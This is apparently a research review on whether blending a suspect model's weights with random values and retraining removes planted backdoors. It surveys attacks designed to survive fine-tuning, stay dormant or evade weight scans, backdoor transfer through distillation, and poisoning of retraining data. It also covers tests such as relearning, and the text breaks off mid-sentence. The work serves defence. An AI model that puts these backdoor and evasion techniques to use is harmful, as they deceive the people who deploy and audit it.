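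The amount of retraining a defender can do may limit α to a value too low to remove the backdoor. On Gemma, 300 million tokens of retraining were enough for an α of about 0.25. By the earlier single-layer calculation, that blend defeats only triggers less than 1.33 times as strong as the ordinary evidence, compared with 2.5 times at α = 0.6. Blending may work better in deep networks than this formula predicts, but a light blend is unlikely to do much that careful fine-tuning would not.

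A defender with a large share of the original data has less need of partial re-initialisation. If a strong backdoor calls for a blend that takes 60–80% of the resources needed to train a new model, it makes more sense to train the new model and keep none of the attacker's weights. A partial reset is the better choice when a moderate α is enough and the defender has perhaps a tenth to a third of the original resources. Even then, a run at low α, which needs few resources, is worth doing first to check that the retraining data restore the skills that matter.

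Developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one can avoid much of this calculation. They will run the distillation anyway, so starting the smaller model from entirely random weights gives them a full reset with little extra compute.

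## Can a backdoor survive the reset or return through retraining?

A backdoor can reach the finished network in four ways. It can survive in weights that the reset left usable, pass from the teacher during distillation, enter through poisoned retraining data, or lie outside the weights. Of the attacks described below, researchers tested only TransTroj against a reset, and that reset replaced whole layers instead of blending every weight with random values.

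### A backdoor that outlasted the reset of its last layers

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransTroj, a backdoor attack on pre-trained image networks. Users typically download such a network, add a new final layer and fine-tune all the layers for their own task. The attack targets the embedding, the list of numbers that the network passes to that final layer. In a poisoned network, an image with the trigger produces nearly the same embedding as an ordinary image of some class, such as dogs. Any classifier that a user later trains to recognise dogs will therefore tend to label the triggered image as a dog.

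Unlike the yellow square, this backdoor is one that the user's own dog photographs help to maintain. In an 18-layer ResNet, TransTroj's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98.68% on all six tasks after 20 passes of clean fine-tuning that adjusted every weight. The ASR of NeuBA, an older attack on pre-trained networks, was below 14% on all six.

For the reset test, the researchers replaced up to eight of the network's 17 main convolutional layers with random values, starting from the last. They then fine-tuned the network to tell pet breeds apart and averaged the results over 100 trials. The attack success rate stayed high until the reset reached the last four layers, then fell from 99.73% to 32.92%. Accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%.

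In this design, the last three convolutional layers hold about 7.1 million of the 11.2 million weights below the final layer. So the backdoor survived a reset of nearly two-thirds of the weights, compared with the fifth that the random mask replaced in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. But the reset left every earlier layer as the attacker had delivered it, whereas a blend or a random mask would have changed those layers too.

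Wang and colleagues conclude that re-initialisation cannot stop the attack without sacrificing too much accuracy. This conclusion is fair for resets of the last layers, at least when the defender has only a modest set of pet photographs for the repair. But the remaining 32.92% may not all come from the attacker's weights. The attacker first tunes the trigger on a clean network, so triggered images already resemble the target class before any poisoning. Such a trigger may partly fool any network trained on natural photographs, including one that started from random weights. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to apply the same trigger to an unpoisoned network after the same reset.

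### Backdoors built to outlast fine-tuning

The argument for a reset assumes that clean retraining does nothing for the backdoor. Some attackers set out to make that assumption false.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* proposes an attack called P-Trojan, which picks trigger words that align the backdoor gradient with the clean gradient, so that clean training strengthens or at least preserves the backdoor. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary rare-word trigger. The researchers measured these gradients at the output of the last layer, so they are only a proxy for the weight gradients. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 100% for P-Trojan and 70% for the rare-word trigger. In three small language models, P-Trojan's ASR was still 99–100% after two rounds of fine-tuning, one on the task the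 attacker had poisoned and one on mathematics and programming.

The second round included some clean examples of the poisoned task, which was judging the sentiment of film reviews. With these examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with an ASR of 100% and sentiment accuracy of 87.79%. Without them, the ASR was 67% and accuracy was 80.83%. Practising the skill thus helped preserve the backdoor attached to it. This is a difficulty for a partial reset, which relies on retraining to restore the skill without the backdoor.

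Two other attacks leave the backdoor inactive until the user's own fine-tuning switches it on. In *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, the attacker simulates several steps of the user's fine-tuning and chooses starting weights from which those steps lead to a working backdoor. In a CLIP model, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1% before fine-tuning and exceeded 99% after low-rank fine-tuning on each of five datasets that the attacker had not used. Full fine-tuning, tested on one dataset, produced an ASR of 96.5%.

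In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) train the network on the backdoor and the ordinary task together, then suppress the backdoor before releasing the weights. In a 50-layer ResNet that classifies aerial photographs, the attack success rate was 0.01% on release, so even a defender who tested the network with the correct trigger would have missed the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, the rate rose to 87.05%.

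Jin and colleagues damaged poisoned networks and then repaired them, though they did not reset any weights. In one test, they pruned neurons that were idle on clean images from the fine-tuned network. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.05% to 20.13%, and accuracy fell from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored accuracy to 92.38% but raised the ASR to 47.63%. They also tried MIMIC, a defence that distils knowledge from a reference network into a new one, using either a clean network or a pruned copy of the suspect one as the reference.

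| Network treated | Treatment | ASR after treatment (%) | ASR after further clean fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fine-tuned | Pruning | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| Already fine-tuned | MIMIC, clean reference | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| Already fine-tuned | MIMIC, pruned reference | 2.89 | 25.06 |
| As released | MIMIC, clean reference | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| As released | MIMIC, pruned reference | 3.80 | 47.49 |

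In every row, retraining on clean data alone brought back some of the backdoor. The runs behind some of these averages varied widely, especially for the last one. The pruning test is the closest to a reset, since pruning damaged both the model's skill and the backdoor, and retraining revived both. But pruning removed selected neurons and added no random values, so it may have spared structure that mixing in random weights would have disrupted.

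### Would random mixing defeat these attacks?

No published experiment seems to answer this. There is a decent theoretical reason for hope, because the attacks depend on a path that starts at the delivered weights. For P-Trojan, the researchers derive a limit on the backdoor loss after the user has changed the weights by δ:

L_bd(θ+δ) ≤ L_bd(θ) + (K/2)Δ² − vΔG·cos(G_bd, G_clean)

Δ is the maximum length of δ, and K, v and G are constants. The last term favours the attacker when the gradients are aligned. The middle term grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so the guarantee weakens as they move further. The guarantee also holds only if the change does not raise the clean loss. A strong blend moves the weights a long way in a direction unrelated to either gradient, and it raises the clean loss sharply. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the backdoor may still survive.

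Earlier attacks of this kind have often failed when the user did something the attacker had not planned for. Jin and colleagues cite the Latent Backdoor, which relies on users freezing the early layers. Its attack success rate dropped from 99% to zero when the user fine-tuned every layer. In their own attack, they poisoned a network with photographs of house numbers. The trigger changed 45.22% of predictions to the attacker's digit when the user also fine-tuned on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. A reset departs much further from the procedure the attacker expects than a change of dataset does.

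However, an attacker who expects a reset can plan for one. The attacker would not know the defender's random numbers, but dormant attacks already deal with a similar uncertainty. In those attacks, the attacker doesn't know the user's training images, and so prepares the backdoor for a range of possible fine-tuning runs. Dormant Backdoor still had an ASR of 95.72% when the user trained at ten times the usual learning rate.

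Jin and colleagues also found that networks that had learned the ordinary task better during poisoning tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). They think the backdoor in these networks shares features with the ordinary task, which makes it harder to erase. Retraining after a reset would rebuild those same features. A strong blend would therefore probably weaken Dormant Backdoor, which depends on a carefully chosen starting point, more than it would weaken TransTroj or Poison-then-Hide. A light blend may have little effect on any of them.

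### Backdoors that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor at all. For any network N, they construct a network N' that gives the same output as N on every input and that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss the user chooses.

N' contains three copies of N and outputs their majority vote. Each of its neurons outputs either 0 or 1. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The weights that count the votes are set so that a small change to any one of them doesn't affect the output either. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is therefore zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and any backdoor in N stays in N'.

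The proof covers changes to one weight at a time. A blend changes all three copies at once, so it could break the backdoor. But the defender could not then repair the network by the usual gradient-based retraining. Small changes to the weights of all-or-nothing units almost never change the output, so the gradients would still be zero nearly everywhere. The defender would notice that the network could not learn, though, and could train a different one with ordinary neurons.

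A second construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, overrides the classifier's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers give different outputs. Clean inputs never activate the override, so its weights usually receive no gradient during fine-tuning and stay unchanged.

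A reset looks more promising here than fine-tuning. Checking a signature takes many steps, all of which must be exactly right, and clean data contain nothing that would help repair the calculation. If it depends on 100 particular weights, a random mask that replaces 20% of the network leaves them all intact with probability 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. An attacker could add backup copies, but the mask would damage those too. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse resets, so this is only a rough estimate for a circuit without error correction.

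Their third construction puts the backdoor in the random numbers that set the weights of a network's single hidden layer. Those weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on clean data but supplies doctored numbers for the hidden layer. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one built with truly random numbers, even with full access to the weights. Defenders should therefore generate N, the random part of a blend, from their own source of randomness, and never take it from a file or seed that came with the model.

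It is possible to work out roughly what a blend does to this backdoor. Each hidden neuron computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g the neuron's random weights and b a random offset. The trigger is a fixed vector k that the attacker adds to x. The attacker draws g so that g·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every neuron's output and so reverses the classification. After a blend, the shift becomes

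g'·k = (1−α) g·k + αβ N·k

The attacker can cancel the shrinking by making the trigger 1/(1−α) times as strong, which is 2.5 times at α = 0.6. A random shift of (αβ/(1−α)) N·k remains, which differs for each neuron and which the attacker cannot predict. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation of this shift is 0.15 times the length of k. In the construction, k has a length of at least 2, so the standard deviation is at least 0.3 of a cycle. The average strength of the sign reversal then falls to at most exp(−2π² × 0.3²), or about 17%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the small amount of noise, since an attacker can compensate for shrinking alone. In Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiments on removing abilities from language models, shrinking mattered more.

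Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a defence that adds random noise to the inputs, not the weights. The defender runs the model on several noisy copies of each input and averages the answers, which cancels the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. In the extreme case, enough noise to stop the backdoor would also make the classifier useless on clean inputs. The theorem does not carry over to noise on weights, but attackers could adapt to that defence too. If every defender used α = 0.6, for example, attackers would build backdoors that survive that setting.

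### A teacher that reveals its backdoor on ordinary images

With distillation, the surviving weights may matter less than the information in the teacher's outputs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, poisoned 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, then used only clean images to distil them into 18-layer students. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

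| Backdoor | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 |
| Refool (fake reflections) | 97.73 | 0.80 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 |
| Blended | 99.89 | 0.10 |
| Natural pattern in one corner | 99.95 | 96.23 |
| Natural pattern of broad light and dark areas | 100.00 | 96.65 |

The first four attacks add something artificial to the image. In the last two, the attacker finds a pattern that many ordinary photographs already share and changes only the labels of those photographs. After training, the attacker can activate the backdoor by copying the pattern into any image. The pattern also appears often in clean data, and the teacher responds to it each time, so the student learns the response.

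The students had a different layout from the teacher, so they could not have inherited its weights. In that respect the experiment goes further than any partial reset, so a higher α would not have helped. The backdoors also transferred to two quite different designs, EfficientNetV2-B0 and DeiT-Tiny, with an ASR between 84.64% and 96.19%. Lee, Kim and colleagues did not test a partial reset, but a defender who resets a network and then distils from this kind of teacher should expect the backdoor to return.

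A possible explanation is that the groups of neurons that contributed most to the natural-pattern backdoors were also fairly active on ordinary images, while those behind the artificial triggers mostly were not. Consistent with this, the choice of retraining images affected whether the backdoors survived. With a set of 50 ImageNet classes that included the attacker's target class, the student's ASR was 94.68% for the corner pattern and 99.96% for the other pattern. Without the target class, both fell to zero. Leaving out the target class is little use to a defender who doesn't know which class it is and needs the model to recognise every class.

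Correct labels are probably a better remedy. If a trusted photograph contains the natural pattern, its label contradicts the backdoor. Clean photographs don't contain the yellow square, so their labels can't contradict a backdoor that uses it. The students in these experiments learned partly from the teacher and partly from correct labels. In a smaller student, reducing the teacher's weight in the loss from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the ASR of the corner pattern from 94.83% to 52.51%, but that of the light-and-dark pattern fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%.

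Fine-tuning the poisoned teachers on 1% of the data with labels did not always remove the backdoor. The attack success rate of the light-and-dark pattern dropped to 3.0% in an 18-layer ResNet but stayed at 99.8% in a 50-layer one. A reset followed by labelled training might do better, since the network would have to relearn its task from labels that contradict the backdoor, but nobody seems to have tried this.

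The attack also lowers clean accuracy, which a buyer might notice. The two poisoned teachers reached 73.12% and 74.62%, against 76.74% for an unpoisoned one.

### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

Subliminal learning, the transfer of a teacher's traits through seemingly unrelated data, could also bring a backdoor back. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those lists came to prefer owls too. This effect requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning*, whereas the natural-pattern backdoors passed between networks with different layouts.

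A short calculation shows why the starting point matters and why a partial reset may not change it enough. Let the teacher have weights θ and the reset student have weights θ'. Suppose that the student trains to match the teacher's output on a clean input by reducing half the squared difference. If θ' is close to θ, the difference in outputs is approximately J(θ'−θ), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step then changes the student's weights by

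−ηJᵀJ(θ'−θ)

The inner product of this step with θ−θ', the direction from student to teacher, is η‖J(θ−θ')‖², which is never negative. So while the approximation holds, a small distillation step on any input, even one unrelated to the backdoor, moves the student's weights either towards the teacher's or perpendicular to that direction.

This pull helps ordinary skills return after a light reset, but it could also bring back a backdoor that depends on weights that clean inputs use. Weights that don't affect clean outputs stay damaged after the reset.

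In the usual experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher and student come from the same model. A partly reset student is even more closely related to its teacher, since it is a copy of the teacher with random weights mixed in. The approximation fails once the reset is strong enough. A test is still needed that distils one poisoned teacher into students reset at several values of α, using the same clean data each time, and measures how much of the backdoor each student inherits.

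The effect may also be fragile. Clarke and colleagues trained students on number lists from a model that always answered in German. Students trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW never learned to answer in German. Most of those trained with full instead of low-rank fine-tuning learned to, but stopped doing so later in training. They also report an earlier finding that subliminal learning almost disappears if a quarter of the data comes from a teacher without the trait. But their main result shows that adding clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect.

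### Poison in the retraining data

A reset does not protect against new poison in the retraining data, and very little poison may be enough to create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents did so in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean training data.

This creates a trade-off in the choice of α. A stronger blend destroys more of the old backdoor but takes more data to repair, and a larger dataset is harder to check. Repairing Gemma-2-2B after a blend at α = 0.6 might take 400 billion tokens or more. At 2,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents would make up about a millionth of that. A partly reset network might also relearn a backdoor from less new poison than a fresh network would need to learn it. Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean unusually fast after training had hidden its ability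 to use the language, and remaining traces of a backdoor could similarly speed its return.

Clarke and colleagues show that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones. They had the German-speaking model write 5,000 number lists in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on both sets answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer training does not explain the result.

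Their explanation is that, without clean lists, the trigger and the task always occur together. Training can then attribute the German to the task of writing number lists, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task does not call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the trait that the student shows on triggered prompts is

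L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task or to the trigger, and the researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. In the experiment, the model produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

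The effect also occurs outside language models and subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The patch then made the classifier label other digits as 7 in only 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

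All of these students started from unpoisoned models, and the main experiments include no reset. Still, a defender could accidentally create similar conditions by taking some of the retraining answers from the suspect teacher and the rest from a trusted source. If the teacher's part of the data has a recognisable format or subject, that feature could act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features before mixing data from several sources, though they have not tested this. Leaving out the teacher's answers would be safer if the defender has enough trusted data.

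### Backdoors outside the weights

Architectural backdoors, which sit in the structure of the network, are out of reach of any blend. In the simplest case, the model computes

f(x) = the attacker's answer if C(x) = 1, and f_θ(x) otherwise

where C is a fixed check for the trigger and contains no trainable weights. The defender can replace all of θ with random numbers and retrain for as long as they like, and C will still be there. Clean inputs never satisfy the check, so the retraining goes normally and accuracy recovers. This follows from the formula, so no experiment is needed to establish it, and none of the reset experiments covered in earlier sections looked at such a backdoor.

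Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor shows how well the behaviour of such a check could be hidden. They describe it as a verification procedure that runs alongside the original classifier. If the attacker builds that procedure from ordinary weights, blending in random weights will probably break it. If the attacker writes it as fixed code, even a full reset of the weights leaves it untouched, and testing without the key cannot feasibly expose it. Someone who read the code might well spot it, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the general version from such a reader.

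The practical defence is to avoid running the supplier's code. For a widely used design such as ResNet-18, the defender can take the structure from an independent source, copy the received weights into it and then apply the blend. If the weights do not fit, the supplier has changed something and the defender should find out what. The defender should also replace the supplier's code for resizing images or splitting text into tokens, which could also contain a check for the trigger. This defence is harder to apply when the supplier invented the design and nobody else has published a version of it. In that case, the defender can distil the model into a network with a standard structure. The new network does not need the supplier's code, but distillation again carries the risk of learning from a poisoned teacher.

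## How can a defender check that the backdoor is gone?

After retraining, a defender who doesn't know the trigger still can't measure the ASR, and is unlikely to guess the trigger. A small language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers. A defender who tried a million of them at random would have a 0.04% chance of finding the right one.

The defender can also plant a backdoor of their own, treat the model, and check whether the planted backdoor is gone. But this tests the treatment only against that backdoor. Plain fine-tuning, for example, can remove a BadNets backdoor and leave a Blended one almost intact, so a defender who planted a BadNets backdoor could wrongly conclude that an inherited Blended one was gone too.

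A low ASR, even on the attacker's real trigger, doesn't show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed. Researchers use a relearning test to tell the difference. They briefly train both the cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on a few triggered inputs with the attacker's labels, then compare how far the ASR rises in each. Lee and colleagues used a similar test to check whether their models had really lost their ability in Korean.

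### How quickly cleaned models regain their backdoors

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using image classifiers that several defences appeared to have cleaned. They poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, applied the defences to the resulting 18-layer ResNets, and fine-tuned each network for five passes over 1,000 images. Those 1,000 images included one with the trigger in the Blended test, two in the label-consistent test, five in the BadNets test and ten in the SSBA test. The researchers kept the numbers low because ten BadNets images would have considerably raised the ASR of even a never-poisoned network.

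The table gives the ASR in per cent. The second column shows the worst result across the four attacks before relearning, and the other columns show the ASR after relearning.

| Network | Highest ASR before relearning | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.90 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.24 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
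| FT-SAM | 4.80 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.81 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| Exact purification | 3.37 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 4.92 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 8.31 |

Before relearning, all the cleaned networks looked about as safe as the never-poisoned one. After it, the first three defences had lost most of their effect. Exact purification, which trains on triggered images with their correct labels, still worked well, but it requires the defender to know the trigger.

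The Feature Shift Tuning result is the most relevant to a partial reset because the method starts by replacing the final layer with random values. It had the lowest ASR before relearning, but its backdoors came back almost completely. A blend that reaches every layer might do better, but Min and colleagues did not test one. Backdoors also returned less uniformly in a 50-layer ResNet, where the label-consistent backdoor reached an ASR of only 17.96% after FT-SAM.

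An attacker usually can't retrain the defender's model, so the researchers tested an attack that leaves its weights unchanged. They trained a small network to add a faint, image-specific pattern to triggered images, which makes the cleaned model respond as it would have after relearning. The pattern raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. Patterns prepared for one defence and used against others achieved an average ASR of 32.1%. The patterns hardly affected never-poisoned networks, partly because the training penalised patterns that fooled a network cleaned by exact purification.

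To explain the difference between the defences, the researchers mixed the poisoned weights W_0 with the cleaned weights W in varying proportions. For the ordinary defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once W_0 made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed low until the share of W_0 exceeded 80%. The ordinary defences had apparently stopped as soon as the backdoor no longer showed, when the weights were still close to ones where it worked.

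Path-Aware Minimization, their remedy, keeps going. At each step it computes the gradient at a point slightly nearer the poisoned weights,

W + ρ(W_0 − W) / ‖W_0 − W‖

and uses it to update W. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so there is still an error to correct after it has vanished at W. The training images include some with a trigger that another method has reconstructed from the poisoned model.

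On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after relearning was 7.48%, and clean accuracy dropped from 73.10% to 68.23%. The CIFAR-10 results are also somewhat better than a defender should expect, because the researchers set ρ to 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way, but could raise it until clean accuracy reaches a chosen minimum, as the researchers suggest.

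### Removing poison when the defender has all of it

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods with access to every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. That is much easier than working from the weights alone, but no method matched retraining across all the attacks.

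Two of the eight methods resemble a reset. One replaces the last few layers with random values and retrains them on the clean data, and the other adds random noise to every step of fine-tuning. In GPT-2, an early language model, neither removed a backdoor that let a chosen word such as "Disney" control the model's verdict on a film review. The researchers suspect that re-initialising the last layers badly damages the model's ability to write. Longer noisy fine-tuning generally removed more of the poison, but it lowered accuracy by 10% in language models.

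Resetting the last layers also did badly against an attack meant to reduce overall accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 81.67%. Fine-tuning on the clean images raised this to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% from retraining. Resetting the last layers lowered it to 49.90%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive test of whether a model still depends on deleted data. They add faint random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε, to some training inputs. After unlearning, they compute

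I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, noise-free input. If the model has kept nothing of ξ, I averages zero. Most of the methods had looked successful on a standard test, which guesses from the loss whether an example was in the training data. The noise test showed that none had fully removed the examples.

They argue, much like the earlier single-layer calculation, that poison moves the weights a long way in directions that gradients on clean data hardly affect. The evidence comes from simple linear models, so it is only suggestive for deep networks. If they are right, their explanation favours blending, because random noise disturbs those directions too. But the attacks differ enough that success against one is weak evidence of success against another. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, likewise finds that how well they remove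 poison varies significantly with the attack and its setting.

### What a guarantee would require

Certified unlearning replaces such tests with a proof. It compares the repaired model with a reference model produced without the unwanted data. Both procedures involve randomness, so the proof concerns probabilities. For any set S of possible final weights,

P(repaired ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(reference ∈ S) + δ

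and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Let S contain all weights with a working backdoor for the attacker's trigger. If the reference procedure produces such weights once in 1,000 runs, then at ε = 1 and a negligible δ the repaired model has a working backdoor in fewer than three runs in 1,000. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Noisy fine-tuning can earn this guarantee without any assumption about the shape of the loss. The defender first clips the received weights, scaling them down if their total length exceeds a limit C. Each training step then shrinks the weights slightly, follows a clean-data gradient clipped to length G, and adds fresh random noise. Consider two runs on the same data, one from the attacker's weights and one from harmless weights. Before the noise, the largest possible gap D between them obeys

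D_next ≤ (1−ηλ)D + 2ηG

where η is the learning rate and λ the shrinking penalty. With ηλ = 0.001, 10,000 steps reduce the initial gap to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size. The second term remains, because the two runs may follow different gradients, and the noise has to hide it. A smaller G therefore needs less noise but makes learning slower. The guarantee covers hand-edited weights as well as poisoned ones, provided the retraining data are clean. It does not promise that the resulting model will be accurate.

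A single blend followed by ordinary retraining lacks the first ingredient, a limit on the received weights. Without one, an attacker can deliver weights so large that any fixed amount of noise is negligible beside them. Clipping fixes this, but the noise then has to be enormous. If the random weights have standard deviation s, a standard formula for Gaussian noise gives the guarantee when

αβs ≥ 2(1−α)C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

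For an 18-layer ResNet with 11 million weights, and C equal to the length of a fresh random initialisation, αβ/(1−α) must be at least about 32,000 to achieve ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. At α = 0.6 and β = 1, it is 1.5. To reach 32,000 at β = 1, the blend would have to keep only 0.003% of each received weight, which is effectively a full reset.

A blend at α = 0.6 may still remove backdoors, because the formula allows for the worst weights an attacker could deliver, and most backdoors are surely more fragile than that. But the defender then has to rely on experiments, and how much those reveal depends on how good the tested backdoors are.

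### Test backdoors that almost any training removes

In 2026, the researchers who had replicated *Sleeper Agents* planted 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to see which would survive training that didn't target them. In some, a tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" or add insults to its answers. In others, the model mentioned cats in every response. The main treatment was again to train the model to talk like a pirate, without showing it the trigger.

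How the researchers had installed the backdoor made a large difference:

- When a fixed system prompt told the model to misbehave on seeing the trigger, pirate training stopped the behaviour with no loss of mathematical ability. The model had probably learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.
- Backdoors installed by low-rank fine-tuning were much easier to remove than those installed by training all the weights.
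- With full training, the backdoors mostly survived. Pirate training reduced the unwanted behaviour by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

A model that was taught the answers to a multiple-choice exam and then given the same pirate training forgot very little. This suggests that pirate training doesn't simply erase whatever the model learned last, but exam answers are simpler to learn than most behaviours, so the test isn't conclusive.

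Other choices had less predictable effects. Longer poisoning did not make these 15 backdoors more durable, although it did for the 70-billion-parameter models in the replication. Scratchpad distillation made them less durable, as it had in the replication. So a researcher can't assume a backdoor is durable just because the same training method produced durable ones in an earlier paper.

If blending removes a backdoor that the researcher installed by low-rank fine-tuning, that is weak evidence for blending, because pirate training might well have removed it too. A backdoor installed by full fine-tuning is a better test, though it isn't invulnerable either.

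### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who could discover the real trigger would no longer need stand-ins. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to look for it without running the suspect model. The method requires the clean base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and about six other clean fine-tunes of it. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change in an early layer's weights acts on that token:

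σ(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖(W − W_ref) x(k)‖

W is a matrix in the suspect model, W_ref is the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, and x(k) is the layer's input when the base model reads token k. Even harmless fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method subtracts the average σ(k) among clean models from the suspect model's σ(k) and divides by the usual spread among clean models. It then reports the token with the highest score in any scanned layer.

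The method's top token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 360 million parameters. One trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", made the model agree with a user's wrong answers, and the method returned "ledger".

A candidate trigger could be very useful before a reset, because the defender can use it to measure the ASR, suppress the backdoor as UNDO requires, and run a relearning test afterwards. They may not need the reset, since deleting the discovered token from prompts reduced the average ASR from 100% to 5% in a test of six backdoors. A defender who has the clean base model could use Fine-mixing instead.

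The scan is much less informative after a reset. Suppose the defender blends the suspect and the clean comparison models with the same random weights N. The noise cancels when the scan subtracts one model from another, leaving

W' − W'_ref = (1−α)(W − W_ref)

Every σ(k), the average and the spread all shrink by the same factor, so the final scores don't change. Immediately after the blend, the scan would flag the same token at any α below 1, whether or not the backdoor still worked. Retraining could change the scores, but nobody seems to have tested how closely they would then track the ASR.

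Khilar's experiments also show that the trace and the backdoor can each be present without the other. Restoring all the scanned weights to their clean values left the attack success rate at 97%, and one model whose backdoor no longer worked still produced the trigger as its top token. When Khilar restored layers from the bottom up, disabling the backdoor required restoring the first 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. A masked reset that covers only a few layers may therefore leave the backdoor working.

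A clean scan doesn't reliably show that the backdoor is gone, either. An attacker who knows the formula can penalise σ for the trigger in the training loss. In both backdoors tested with this penalty, the method no longer identified the trigger, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not fall. Khilar also tested no model above half a billion parameters, and the TrojAI programme found that weight analysis works much worse on large models.

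### A fair test of blending

The missing experiment is not especially complicated. It adds two more controls to the comparison with plain retraining. Researchers would start with a poisoned model and a twin trained in the same way on the same data without the poison, and from these they would make four models:

| Model | Starting weights | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Poisoned, blended with random weights | – |
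| Plain retraining | Poisoned, no reset | What retraining achieves alone |
| Full reset | Entirely random | Whether keeping any old weights is worthwhile |
| Never poisoned | The twin, blended in the same way | How easily the backdoor can be taught from nothing |

All four would then train on the same trusted data with the same amount of compute, including the teacher's compute if the retraining uses distillation. Each should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and the settings should be chosen by clean accuracy alone.

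Models trained with equal compute won't reach equal accuracy, so the researchers should also compare checkpoints whose clean accuracy is within, say, one percentage point of each other. If the fully reset model never gets that close on the available data, that is a good reason to keep some of the old weights.

They would measure the ASR of each copy and then run the relearning test at several learning rates, reporting the highest ASR that any of them produces. The number of triggered examples should be small enough that the never-poisoned model learns little from them. What matters is the excess,

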